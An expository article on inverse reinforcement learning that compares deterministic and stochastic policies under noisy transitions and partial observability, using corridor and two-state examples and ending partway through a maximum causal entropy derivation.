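# Deterministic or stochastic policies in inverse reinforcement learning when environments are noisy and partly observed

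## What inverse reinforcement learning returns, and the three policies involved

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with demonstrations by an expert, either a person or another system, and searches for a reward function that would explain them. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, quote his statement of it: given measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

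IRL therefore directly produces a reward function. A machine cannot act on a reward function alone, so IRL methods also use it to plan and return a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Learning the reward is useful because a reward for reaching the exit still makes sense in a new building, where a policy copied from the old one may fail.

Someone still has to choose what kind of policy the machine should run. A deterministic policy always takes the same action for a given input, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random, with fixed probabilities for that input. Either kind can work with or without memory of the past. Actions with unreliable effects and sensors with limited reach affect this choice in different ways.

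### A slipping robot in a corridor

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example of a noisy, partly observed environment. A robot stands in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. A star in square 3 marks the goal. The robot has two actions, EAST and WEST. Each works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot moves the opposite way. If a wall blocks the movement, the robot stays where it is. Its sensor reports only whether it is on the star, so squares 1, 2 and 4 look alike.

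The square is the *state*: everything about the present that affects what happens next. The *transition model*, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. For the *reward*, let the robot pay 1 for every step until it reaches the star, where the run ends. The *discounted return* adds up the rewards of a run while shrinking the later ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

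The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite even if a run never ends. Every run here ends, so γ can be 1, and the expected return is then minus the average number of steps.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, a transition model, a reward and a discount factor. The agent always knows its current state, even if it is very unsure where an action will take it. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent instead receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a) after action a has led to state s′, so it may not know which state it is in.

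An agent in a POMDP can still keep track of where it might be. Its *belief* b is a probability distribution over the states, given everything it has observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights it by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of one third in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries EAST and the sensor does not report the star. The prediction put one third on square 3, where the star is, so the observation rules that square out. Rescaling leaves 0.10 on square 1 and 0.45 each on squares 2 and 4. After a second EAST without the star, Kaelbling and colleagues get 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736 for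 the same three squares. The robot most likely started beyond the star and is pushing against the east wall.

### Policies with and without chance, with and without memory

A *deterministic policy* picks one action for each input. A *stochastic policy* gives each action a probability for each input. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that a deterministic policy is a stochastic policy that gives all the probability to one action for each input. Allowing stochastic policies therefore never rules out a deterministic one.

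The other axis is the policy's input. A *memoryless policy* uses only the current observation. A policy can also use the whole history of actions and observations, but with two actions and two observations there are over a million possible histories after ten steps. The belief summarises a history without losing anything relevant to future reward, so a policy can act on the belief instead. A *finite-memory policy* falls between memoryless and full-history policies and keeps a bounded internal record. Choi and Kim write it as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines which arrow to follow to the next node.

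The two axes are independent, and the corridor example shows how much each one matters. The averages below are calculated from the slip rate in the 1998 article, with the robot starting equally often in squares 1, 2 and 4. The article does not report these averages.

| Policy | Class | Average steps to the star |
|---|---|---|
| Always EAST | Deterministic, memoryless | 4.53 |
| EAST with probability 0.77, otherwise WEST | Stochastic, memoryless | 2.94 |
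| EAST, EAST, WEST, then repeat | Deterministic, finite-memory | 2.35 |
| EAST in squares 1 and 2, WEST in square 4 | Deterministic, memoryless, but needs to see the square | 1.56 |

Always EAST is the better of the two deterministic memoryless rules (always WEST takes about 70 steps). But from square 4, the robot reaches the star only when its wheels slip, which takes ten steps on average, and with perfect wheels it would never arrive. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that, in general, deterministic rules from observation to action tend to get stuck in loops, that some randomness helps because the robot then sometimes acts differently in places that look the same, and that memory helps more.

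### Where the randomness comes from

Chance can enter at three points: in the transitions (the wheels slip), in the observations (a sensor misreads) and in the choice of action (the policy draws at random). People often run these together. The formula that Osa and colleagues give for the probability of a whole run, when the state is visible, keeps transitions and action choice apart:

p(run) = p(s₀) · Πₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ)

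Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The environment determines T, and the designer chooses π. A noisy T does not require a noisy π, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

Noisy sensors do not require random actions either. An agent can use noisy observations to update its belief about the state and take one definite action for each belief. The state can also be hidden without sensor noise. The sensor in the corridor never errs, but the robot still does not know which square it is in.

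Random action can also help when the environment itself has no randomness. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, construct a case with two states that look identical, in which every action has a certain result. A memoryless policy that chooses each action with probability one half beats both deterministic memoryless policies, because the agent cannot tell the two states apart and has no memory to help it.

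### The fitting loop

Most IRL methods start with a candidate reward, then repeatedly compute the behaviour it implies, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward to reduce the difference.

Many methods simplify the comparison by writing the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe what happens at each step. The reward is then r = θ·φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and θ their weights. A policy's *feature expectation* is the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. The learner estimates the expert's feature expectation by averaging these totals over the demonstrations.

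*Feature matching* means finding a policy whose feature expectation equals the expert's. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, if the true reward is linear in the features, the expected return is θ times the feature expectation, so a policy that matches the expert's feature expectation earns the same return under the true weights, whatever those are. An approximate match is also useful, because Choi and Kim restate a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showing that, with suitably limited weights, the gap in return is at most the distance between the two feature expectations. But if the expert cares about something that no feature records, a perfect match can still miss it.

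In the corridor example, a single feature equals 1 on every step before the star. A person drives the robot by remote control while watching the whole corridor through an overhead camera. If the driver never errs, the runs average 1.56 steps. The loop begins with a weight of zero, which makes both actions equally good. If the learner assumes that the driver favours better actions but sometimes errs, then at this weight it predicts that the driver chooses each action with equal probability. Runs under that policy average 4 steps.

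Suresh's *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the adjustment as the learner's feature expectation minus the expert's, so a feature's weight falls when the learner collects more of it than the expert does. Here the difference is 2.44, so the weight turns negative and steps are penalized. At a weight of −1, with the error rule set out below, the predicted average falls to 2.10 steps. If the driver had averaged 2.10 steps, the loop would end there. With the flawless driver, the weight would keep falling without limit, because under this assumption only an infinitely strong preference rules out errors.

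Abbeel and Ng's own method replaces this gradient with a search for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then plans a new policy using those weights, adds it to the policies being compared, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Both versions require solving a planning problem in each iteration, which is far harder when the problem is a POMDP.

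Inverse reinforcement learning returns one of many rewards that fit the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the driver's, and rewarding the robot at the star can produce the same driving as penalizing it for each step. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, but others change what a machine does in places the demonstrations never reached.

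### The expert's policy, the behaviour model and the deployed policy

Inverse reinforcement learning involves two policies during fitting and a third afterwards. The *expert's policy* is the one the demonstrator follows, and the learner observes only samples of it. The *behaviour model* is the policy that the fitting procedure assumes the expert would follow for any given reward. The *deployed policy* acts in the environment after fitting.

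Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, list the usual behaviour models. One takes the expert to be exactly optimal. Another takes the expert to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness (causal entropy, in the technical version). A third uses a *softmax*, which makes an action more probable the better it is:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a) / β)

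Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The *temperature* β sets how random the expert's choice is. As β approaches zero, the probability that the expert takes a best action approaches one.

The driver example shows how the three policies can differ. With the camera, the driver's best policy is deterministic and needs no memory (last row of the table). But drivers sometimes press the wrong button. If the behaviour model is strictly deterministic, a single WEST in square 2 has probability zero under any reward that makes EAST the only best action there. The procedure must then reject every sensible reward and keep those under which EAST and WEST are equally good. Gleave and Toyer give this as a reason for a stochastic behaviour model, which can treat such presses as random mistakes. At temperature 1 and a reward of −1 per step, the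 softmax model gives a wrong press a probability of 13 per cent in square 2 and 29 per cent in squares 1 and 4, where a mistake loses less reward.

A stochastic behaviour model is therefore the sensible choice even for an expert who means to act deterministically, but that doesn't mean the robot should act stochastically. If the robot had the camera too, running the softmax would reproduce the driver's errors and take 2.10 steps per run instead of 1.56. Whichever behaviour model they use to fit the reward, Lazzati and Metelli judge the deployed policy by its ordinary expected return, with no bonus for randomness.

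The robot does not have the camera, so it cannot follow the driver's rule, which depends on the number of the square. Because of this *information asymmetry*, the robot needs a different policy. If it can count to three, it does well by repeating the deterministic cycle EAST, EAST, WEST. If it has no memory, it should randomise, choosing EAST with probability 0.77. That probability depends on the layout of the corridor and the slip rate, not on how often the driver errs. Reusing the driver's softmax temperature would also give the robot a stochastic policy, which is the right class if it has no memory. But the randomness would then reflect the driver's errors, and the probabilities would probably be wrong.

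Such mismatches are common outside toy corridor problems. Osa and colleagues describe a person who steers around an obstacle that the robot cannot sense, so the robot learns to make the detour even when nothing is in the way. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) addresses the mismatch by adding a task specification to the demonstrations. In the experiments, this brought the learned policies' performance to a level similar to the expert's.

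The expert, too, may observe the state only partly. A driver who had only the robot's sensor would have to act on a belief about the state, so the same button press in the same square could be right on one occasion and wrong on another. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) models the observed agent as solving a POMDP. It estimates the agent's assumptions about transitions and observations along with the reward, since an odd action may reflect a mistaken model of the world rather than an unusual goal.

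### The decisions, in order

A practitioner has to settle the following, and the early answers limit the later ones.

1. What will the deployed machine observe, how much can it remember, and which class of policy suits that?
2. Which behaviour model should the fit assume, given that actions have random effects and experts make mistakes?
3. Where will the transition model come from, and how accurate does it need to be?
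4. Did the expert see more than the machine will see, or less, and does the fit have to work with beliefs?
5. How many demonstrations can the project afford, and are they enough for the chosen class?
6. Does the policy still work when the slip rate or the sensors differ from the model, and does randomness help it do so?
7. Which policy finally goes into the machine, at what temperature if it is stochastic, and how does it perform with only the machine's own sensors?

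## Matching the policy class to what the agent can observe

The right policy class depends mostly on what the agent can sense and remember. A learned reward determines which actions are worth taking, but it cannot help the agent tell two situations apart. A designer can therefore settle most of the choice between deterministic and stochastic policies before fitting any reward.

### Full observation

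Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, however noisy its transitions are. If the slip rate in the corridor rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the average run with the overhead camera grows from 1.56 to 2.96 steps, but the optimal policy stays the same.

The proof starts by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This count is the *state-action frequency*:

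η(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, Müller and Montúfar (2021) explain that the expected return is, up to a constant factor, the sum of r(s, a) · η(s, a) over all states and actions. The return is therefore linear in the frequencies.

A policy cannot produce just any set of frequencies, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. With μ as the distribution of starting states, this gives one equation for each state s′:

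Σₐ η(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) η(s, a)

These equations are linear too, and the frequencies cannot be negative. The possible frequencies therefore form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner.

The corners are deterministic policies. A corner has at most as many positive frequencies as equations that constrain them, and each state the agent visits contributes one equation. Each visited state must also have at least one action with a positive frequency. So each visited state has exactly one such action, and the policy always takes it there.

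Noise affects this argument only through the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a). Changing them moves the corners, but the shape is still a polytope and its corners are still deterministic policies. If two actions are equally good, a random mixture of them is also optimal, but no better than either one. To find an optimal deterministic policy, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, write the equations above as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and read the policy off the solution.

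### Exceptions: cost limits, feature matching and adaptive opponents

The theorem applies to an agent that maximises one expected return in an environment with fixed rules. Its conclusion may not hold when the designer sets a different objective.

One such case is a hard limit on an expected cost. Suppose a machine has one state and two settings. The fast setting earns 10 per step and causes 3 units of wear, while the slow setting earns 4 and causes 1. Average wear must not exceed 2. The only deterministic memoryless policy within the limit is to always use the slow setting, which earns 4. Choosing each setting with probability one half earns 7 and meets the limit exactly. A machine with memory could instead alternate between the settings. Geometrically, the limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners along the cut, between the old ones. Each limit adds one equation and so allows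 one more positive frequency. With a single cost limit, an agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

Feature matching can also require randomness. Feature expectations are linear in the frequencies, so if the expert mixes actions, the expert's averages can fall between the corners, where no deterministic memoryless policy can match them. The fallible driver from the corridor example averages 2.10 steps. With the camera, the best deterministic memoryless rule averages 1.56 steps and the next best 4.53, so none matches the driver. The robot could match the driver's average by using the second rule in about 18 per cent of runs and the best rule in the others, but it would then be slower than if it always used the best rule. This exception therefore matters only if the designer wants to reproduce the expert's averages rather than earn the highest return.

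An opponent who adapts is a third reason to randomise. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a learner on a version of scissors-paper-stone with five moves. The simulated opponent keeps a record of the learner's choices and plays the best reply to them. A learner that always plays the same move eventually loses every round. The best strategy is to play stone and water with probability 1/3 each and the other three moves with probability 1/9 each, which guarantees an average payoff of at least zero. After 50,000 iterations, the learner's probabilities were all within 0.01 of these values.

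The learner in this game cannot see the opponent's record. If it could, and also knew how the opponent chooses, it could predict the next move and pick a single reply that beats it. So randomness is useful here because of hidden information, even though the game has no noisy sensors. Some designers treat uncertain dynamics as this kind of opponent, and a later section covers whether randomness helps in that case.

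### Two states that look the same

The two-state example by Singh and colleagues shows how much an agent can lose when it cannot tell states apart. The agent has two actions, A and B, and makes the same observation in both states. Action A always leads to the first state and action B to the second. The agent earns +1 for moving to the other state and −1 for staying where it is.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The first step contributes 1 and the later steps contribute 9, which gives the returns below.

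| Policy | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action, at best | +1, then −1 at every later step | −8 |
| A or B with probability one half | 0 on average at every step | 0 |
| A and B in turn, at worst | −1, then +1 at every later step | 8 |
| Best action with the state visible | +1 at every step | 10 |

A deterministic memoryless agent has only two policies, always A and always B, and either one leaves it stuck in one state from the second step onwards. It scores at least 18 points less than an agent that can see the state. Choosing at random recovers 8 of those points, because half of its actions now move it to the other state. Alternating between A and B recovers at least 16, and the agent loses the other two only if its first guess is wrong.

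Alternating is a deterministic policy, but it needs one bit of memory. After the first step, an agent that remembers its last action knows its current state, because A always leads to the first state and B to the second. Randomising without memory only reduces the reward the agent loses by not knowing its state.

The advantage of memory can grow quickly with the size of the problem. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a task that works like a combination lock. The agent must take K different actions in the right order, and any wrong action sends it back to the start. It receives the same observation throughout. When it completes the sequence, it gets a reward of 1, and its next action returns it to the start.

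A deterministic memoryless agent never opens the lock if the sequence has two or more actions. For a sequence of two, the best memoryless policy takes the first action with probability 0.41 and the second with probability 0.59, and earns a reward of 0.146 per step. For a sequence of four, the best one earns only 0.003 per step. An agent that can count its steps would open that lock once every five steps and earn 0.2 per step, over 60 times as much.

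### Acting on a belief

An agent that keeps a full belief does not need to randomise. It always knows its belief, even when it does not know the state, so the POMDP becomes a fully observed decision problem whose states are the beliefs. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, define the reward in this problem as the average of r(s, a) over the original states, weighted by the belief.

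For each belief b and action a, let Q*(b, a) be the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The expected return of a random choice is a weighted average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The agent can therefore do at least as well by taking the action with the highest value.

This argument fails for the memoryless agent because its choice for an observation applies every time that observation occurs. In the two-state example, choosing A now means choosing A at every later step. An agent with a belief can choose A now and B next time because its belief will have changed.

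Exact beliefs require heavy computation mainly during planning. According to Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the computation needed to update a belief grows with the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states, that is roughly a million multiplications per step, which an ordinary processor can do easily. But the number of beliefs the agent might reach grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the planner has to find a good action for each.

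Müller and Montúfar note that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps and undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. The first result puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and solving it may take an enormous amount of time. The second means that no algorithm can solve every case. A belief is also only as accurate as the transition and observation probabilities used to compute it, which the designer in IRL often has to estimate from data.

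### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller is a compromise between tracking a full belief and having no memory. In the version Choi and Kim use, the action depends only on the current memory node. Hudák and colleagues make it depend on the current observation too, which requires fewer nodes, and they allow both the action and the next node to be random.

With a model of the environment, a designer can calculate the expected return of these controllers exactly, but usually has to estimate a recurrent neural network's return from simulated runs. The exact calculation is possible because the pair of environment state and controller node changes according to fixed probabilities, so the return follows from a set of linear equations. Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, build a stochastic finite-state controller that imitates it, and check that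 controller against the model. They report that this method outperforms the best existing solvers on problems with many states.

It is harder to determine how many nodes a controller needs. Kutay and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return that any controller with B bits of memory, or 2ᴮ nodes, must lose. The idea is that memory matters only for distinguishing situations that call for different actions. If two beliefs have the same best action, confusing them loses no return at that step. The unavoidable loss depends on how often the agent meets situations it must tell apart, how much return a wrong action loses there, and how much uncertainty remains after the agent has used both its memory and its current observation.

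One of their examples has an exact answer. An agent drifts at random around a ring of K positions and earns 1 each time it correctly names its position. With probability q its sensor gives the position, and otherwise it gives only the size of the last move. The first reading always gives the position. If the sensor makes no errors and 2ᴮ divides K evenly, the smallest possible loss is

γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) · (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

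With 16 positions, q = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, a perfect agent earns 10. An agent without memory loses at least 6.75 of that. With one bit of memory it loses 6.3, with two bits 5.4, with three bits 3.6, and with four bits nothing. The fourth bit adds more than the first three together, so a designer who stopped after seeing little benefit from the first bit would miss most of the gain.

No general method can find the right controller size in advance. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) notes that performance is highly sensitive to this size and that the minimum memory needed is undecidable. Designers therefore use heuristics. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) briefly runs an existing solver on several versions of a problem, records how many memory nodes the solver uses for each observation, and keeps the largest number for each. Observations that need little memory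 then get few nodes, which saves computation.

The simplest form of memory is a window of the last few observations. Kutay and colleagues point out that a window keeps the most recent information, which may not be the most useful. If a robot passes a sign and then walks down a long blank corridor, a short window no longer includes the sign when the robot reaches the junction where it needs it. A controller can have a node for "the sign pointed left" and stay in it until the junction.

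### How much randomness a memoryless agent needs

Some machines have no room for memory, and even those with memory may be unable to tell some states apart. Montúfar and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves in four directions through a maze of 13 cells and senses only the walls around it. Two of the cells look the same, but the agent needs to go east from one and west from the other. If it always goes the same way when it sees these walls, it loops and never reaches the reward. The best memoryless policy chooses between east and west at random in these cells.

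But the agent doesn't need to randomise everywhere. Call an observation ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. Montúfar and colleagues prove that some optimal memoryless policy is deterministic on every other observation. They express the total amount of randomness as the number of action probabilities that the designer can set freely, and show that an optimal policy needs at most

(number of ambiguous observations) × (number of actions − 1)

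The subtraction is needed because the probabilities for each observation must add up to 1. In an MDP no observation is ambiguous, so the bound is zero and the theorem for full observation follows as a special case. In the corridor, one observation is ambiguous and there are two actions, so the bound is 1, and the one free number is the probability of EAST. In the maze, two observations are ambiguous and there are four actions, so the bound is 6, compared with 30 free probabilities for a general memoryless policy.

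The bound depends only on the sensors and the number of actions, so it holds for any reward, including one that IRL has not yet learned. No smaller bound holds in general, because for any number of ambiguous observations and actions there are problems in which every optimal memoryless policy reaches the bound.

A later result is often more useful when the agent has many actions. Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, prove that if at most k states can produce an observation, the agent needs to randomise among at most k actions when it sees that observation. For example, if two states look the same and the agent has 50 actions, it needs to randomise among at most two of them, so the policy has one free probability for that observation instead of 49. This works because changing the action probabilities for one observation cannot reduce the agent's return if the new mixture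 is at least as good as the old one in each of the k states. These are k linear conditions, and some mixture of at most k actions always satisfies them.

Those k actions need not be the best ones for the k states. Montúfar and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same, where the best action in one is disastrous in the other. A third action carries a small penalty in both states but leads to a state where every action gives a high reward. An agent that could see the state would never choose this third action, yet a memoryless agent may do best by taking it every time. A designer therefore can't find a good memoryless policy by working out the best action for each hidden state and mixing those actions. The same problem arises in IRL when the expert sees more than the machine, because the demonstrations may never include the cautious action that would work best for the machine.

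Montúfar and colleagues also tested whether limiting the randomness speeds up learning. They trained five families of policies on the maze, with 2 to 30 parameters. The two smallest families could not represent a good policy. Of the other three, the smallest, with 23 parameters, learned best. This fits the theory, but the test covered only one maze, and 23 parameters is well above the six that the bound allows.

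### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

A small class of policies can still be hard to search. Vlassis and colleagues report that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow. They prove that finding the best stochastic one is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult. It may be harder still, because it is also at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem that nobody has shown to be in NP.

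The difficulty arises because the agent must act the same way in states that look the same. The designer can no longer adjust the action frequencies for each state separately, as is possible with full observation. The equations now contain products of action probabilities and state frequencies, so the possible frequencies no longer form a simple polytope. A search can then stop at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

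Vlassis and colleagues show that allowing randomness can make the best policy much harder to find, even for an agent that observes nothing. A designer can find this agent's best deterministic policy by trying each action in turn, but finding its best stochastic policy is NP-hard. They also identify a special case in which a deterministic policy is optimal even for this agent, but it requires symmetric transitions and a reward tied to the starting distribution.

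Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) reproduces a table of approximation results showing that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy close to the best memoryless one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Vlassis and colleagues note that published results of this kind cover only deterministic controllers.

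A policy with a fixed amount of memory can be treated as a memoryless policy for a larger problem. Müller and Montúfar explain that a designer can do this by making the memory node part of the observation and the choice of next node part of the action. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses a similar conversion and notes that finding the best deterministic controller of a fixed size is NP-complete. The conversion also extends the bounds on randomness to controllers, with node-observation pairs replacing observations. For some problems, a stochastic controller still beats every deterministic controller with the same number of nodes.

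### What the experiments found

These results concern the worst case, and practical methods often find good policies anyway. In experiments published in 1998, Williams and Singh trained stochastic memoryless policies by making small changes to the action probabilities that increased the average reward.

One test was a grid of 11 squares with a goal and a penalty square. Moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and the agent could sense only walls to its east and west and whether it had reached the goal or penalty square. The learned stochastic policy earned 0.047 per step, about twice the 0.024 of the best deterministic memoryless policy. A method with memory earned 0.12, so randomness closed about a quarter of the gap between it and the deterministic policy.

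In another test, the agent assigned incoming jobs to three servers. It could see each job's type but not how busy the servers were. The best deterministic policy, which sends each job to the server designed for it, places 87 per cent of jobs successfully, while the learned policy placed 95 per cent. Half the jobs were of the first type, and the learned policy sent about a quarter of these to a server that was designed for the rarest type and was less likely to be full. The published figures come from single runs, although Williams and Singh say repeated runs gave similar results.

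Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) make a stronger case for deterministic policies in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps and let the agent use a different rule at each step. Their method improves one step's rule at a time. For each observation at that step, it calculates how likely each hidden state is under the current policy, averages each action's long-term value over those states, and picks the action with the highest average. It then moves to the neighbouring step, sweeping forwards through the task and then backwards.

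Unlike standard policy iteration in an MDP, the method can't safely update all the steps at once. Changing an early action changes which states the agent is likely to be in later, and therefore what a later observation implies about the state. If the method updates one step at a time, the expected return never falls and it always stops at a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

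On a random problem with 20 states, 4 observations, 2 actions and 6 steps, the method found the best of about 16.8 million deterministic policies after 11 changes. On a problem with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, it took 0.7 seconds. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities gradually, took 516 seconds to reach the same return.

The policy-gradient method could randomise but gained nothing from it. This is expected when each step has its own rule, because the agent uses each rule only once per run. If the other rules stay fixed, the return is linear in each rule's action probabilities, so some single action is always at least as good as a mixture. The step number also acts as a form of memory. In the two-state example, the agent needs only a clock to alternate between A and B.

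The two sets of experiments therefore don't conflict. Williams and Singh's agents had to use the same rule at every step and could get stuck repeating an action that did not work, whereas van Zuijlen and Antunes's agents had a clock. Van Zuijlen and Antunes also tested their agents on randomly generated problems, which may contain few of the loops and lookalike places found in buildings. A clock may be much less useful for a robot that runs continuously, because such a robot has no natural starting point to count from.

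One of their variants helps when a good simulator is available. It learns from simulated runs in which the full state is visible, but produces a policy that uses only observations. On a small test problem, it did better than three methods that learned from observations alone.

### Choosing a class in practice

These results suggest adding memory first and randomising only where the agent still cannot tell important states apart.

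1. For each observation that the machine will receive, list the states that could produce it. If there is only ever one, use a deterministic memoryless policy, unless the task has a limit on expected costs or an opponent who adapts.
2. Among the ambiguous observations, find those where the possible states call for different actions. Memory is most valuable there.
3. Add the cheapest useful memory, such as the last action, a step counter or a few recent observations. If that is not enough, try finite-state controllers of increasing size, or a full belief if the model is accurate and planning is affordable. Compare the return at each size with the return under full observation, which no policy can exceed.
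4. If important ambiguity remains, allow randomness for those combinations of memory and observation, using at most as many actions as there are possible states. Run the search from several starting points, and keep the randomness only if it beats the best deterministic policy found with the same memory.

In the corridor, one bit of memory lets the robot go WEST once and EAST after that, which takes 2.78 steps on average. The first move usually ends the runs that start in square 4, where always going EAST does badly. This deterministic rule beats the best memoryless random policy, which takes 2.94 steps. Letting the robot occasionally choose WEST again after the first move saves less than 0.01 steps. Adding a third memory node, used for the cycle EAST, EAST, WEST, reduces the average to 2.35.

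## Fitting a reward when actions have random effects

The driver with the overhead camera has a deterministic best policy, however often the robot's wheels slip. Most methods still need a stochastic behaviour model to fit the driver's reward, because experts deviate, or seem to deviate, from their best policy.

### Deterministic experts and zero probabilities

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000 and took the expert to be optimal. A candidate reward had to give the expert at least as high a return as any other policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write this condition with the state-action frequencies η from the previous section:

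Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) · (η_expert(s, a) − η(s, a)) ≥ 0 for every possible η

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. The conditions for optimality are linear in the reward, so a linear program can search the set. But if the expert makes mistakes, the true reward falls outside it.

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method compares averages, so a single wrong press changes the expert's feature expectation only slightly. But it still searches for weights under which the expert scores higher than every other policy, and such weights may not exist if the expert makes mistakes. The driver averages 2.10 steps, so the best policy (1.56 steps) scores higher if steps are penalized, and a policy that avoids the star (73 steps) scores higher if they are rewarded. The method therefore finds no reward that explains the driver's presses.

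Probabilistic methods instead score a reward by the likelihood of the demonstrations. A run's probability is a product in which only the action probabilities depend on the reward. Under a deterministic model, a single press that the model doesn't predict makes this product zero, even if 9,999 other presses fit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "statistical degeneracy". People in the same observed state typically act differently, but a deterministic model predicts that they all act alike.

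The transition probabilities already account for wheel slips, so a slip doesn't count as a deviation by the expert. To distinguish slips from deviations, the record has to include the driver's button presses as well as the robot's positions. Suppose the driver presses the wrong button 13 per cent of the time in square 2. When the robot then moves from square 2 to square 1, the cause is a wrong press in 58 per cent of cases and a slip in the rest, but the recorded positions are the same either way.

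### Deriving maximum causal entropy IRL

Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy IRL is the most popular probabilistic method, according to Gleave and Toyer, whose derivation the following steps condense. It starts from feature matching. Many policies can match the expert's feature expectation, and the method picks the most random of them:

maximise H(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ · (−log π(aₜ | sₜ)) ]

subject to E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

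H is the *causal entropy*, the sum of how unpredictable each action is given only what the agent knew when it acted. With natural logarithms, a choice between two equally likely actions contributes log 2, or 0.69, and an action that is certain contributes nothing. Choosing the most random policy that fits the data avoids assuming any regularity that the data do not require. It also minimises the expected log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens, if an adversary can choose the true behaviour from everything consistent with the data.

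The next step turns the constraint into a penalty, with one multiplier in θ for each feature:

L(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · ( E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

For a fixed θ, the expert's term is a constant. The policy that maximises L therefore maximises

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

This is the return under the reward θ·φ, plus a bonus for randomness. The multipliers that enforce feature matching have become the reward weights.

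To find the policy, take the last step of a run first. The agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σₐ π(a) · (r(a) − log π(a)), and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another changes nothing, so r(a) − log π(a) is the same for every action. Hence π(a) is proportional to exp r(a), and the value of the step is log Σₐ exp r(a). Working backwards through the run gives the *soft value recursion*:

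Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

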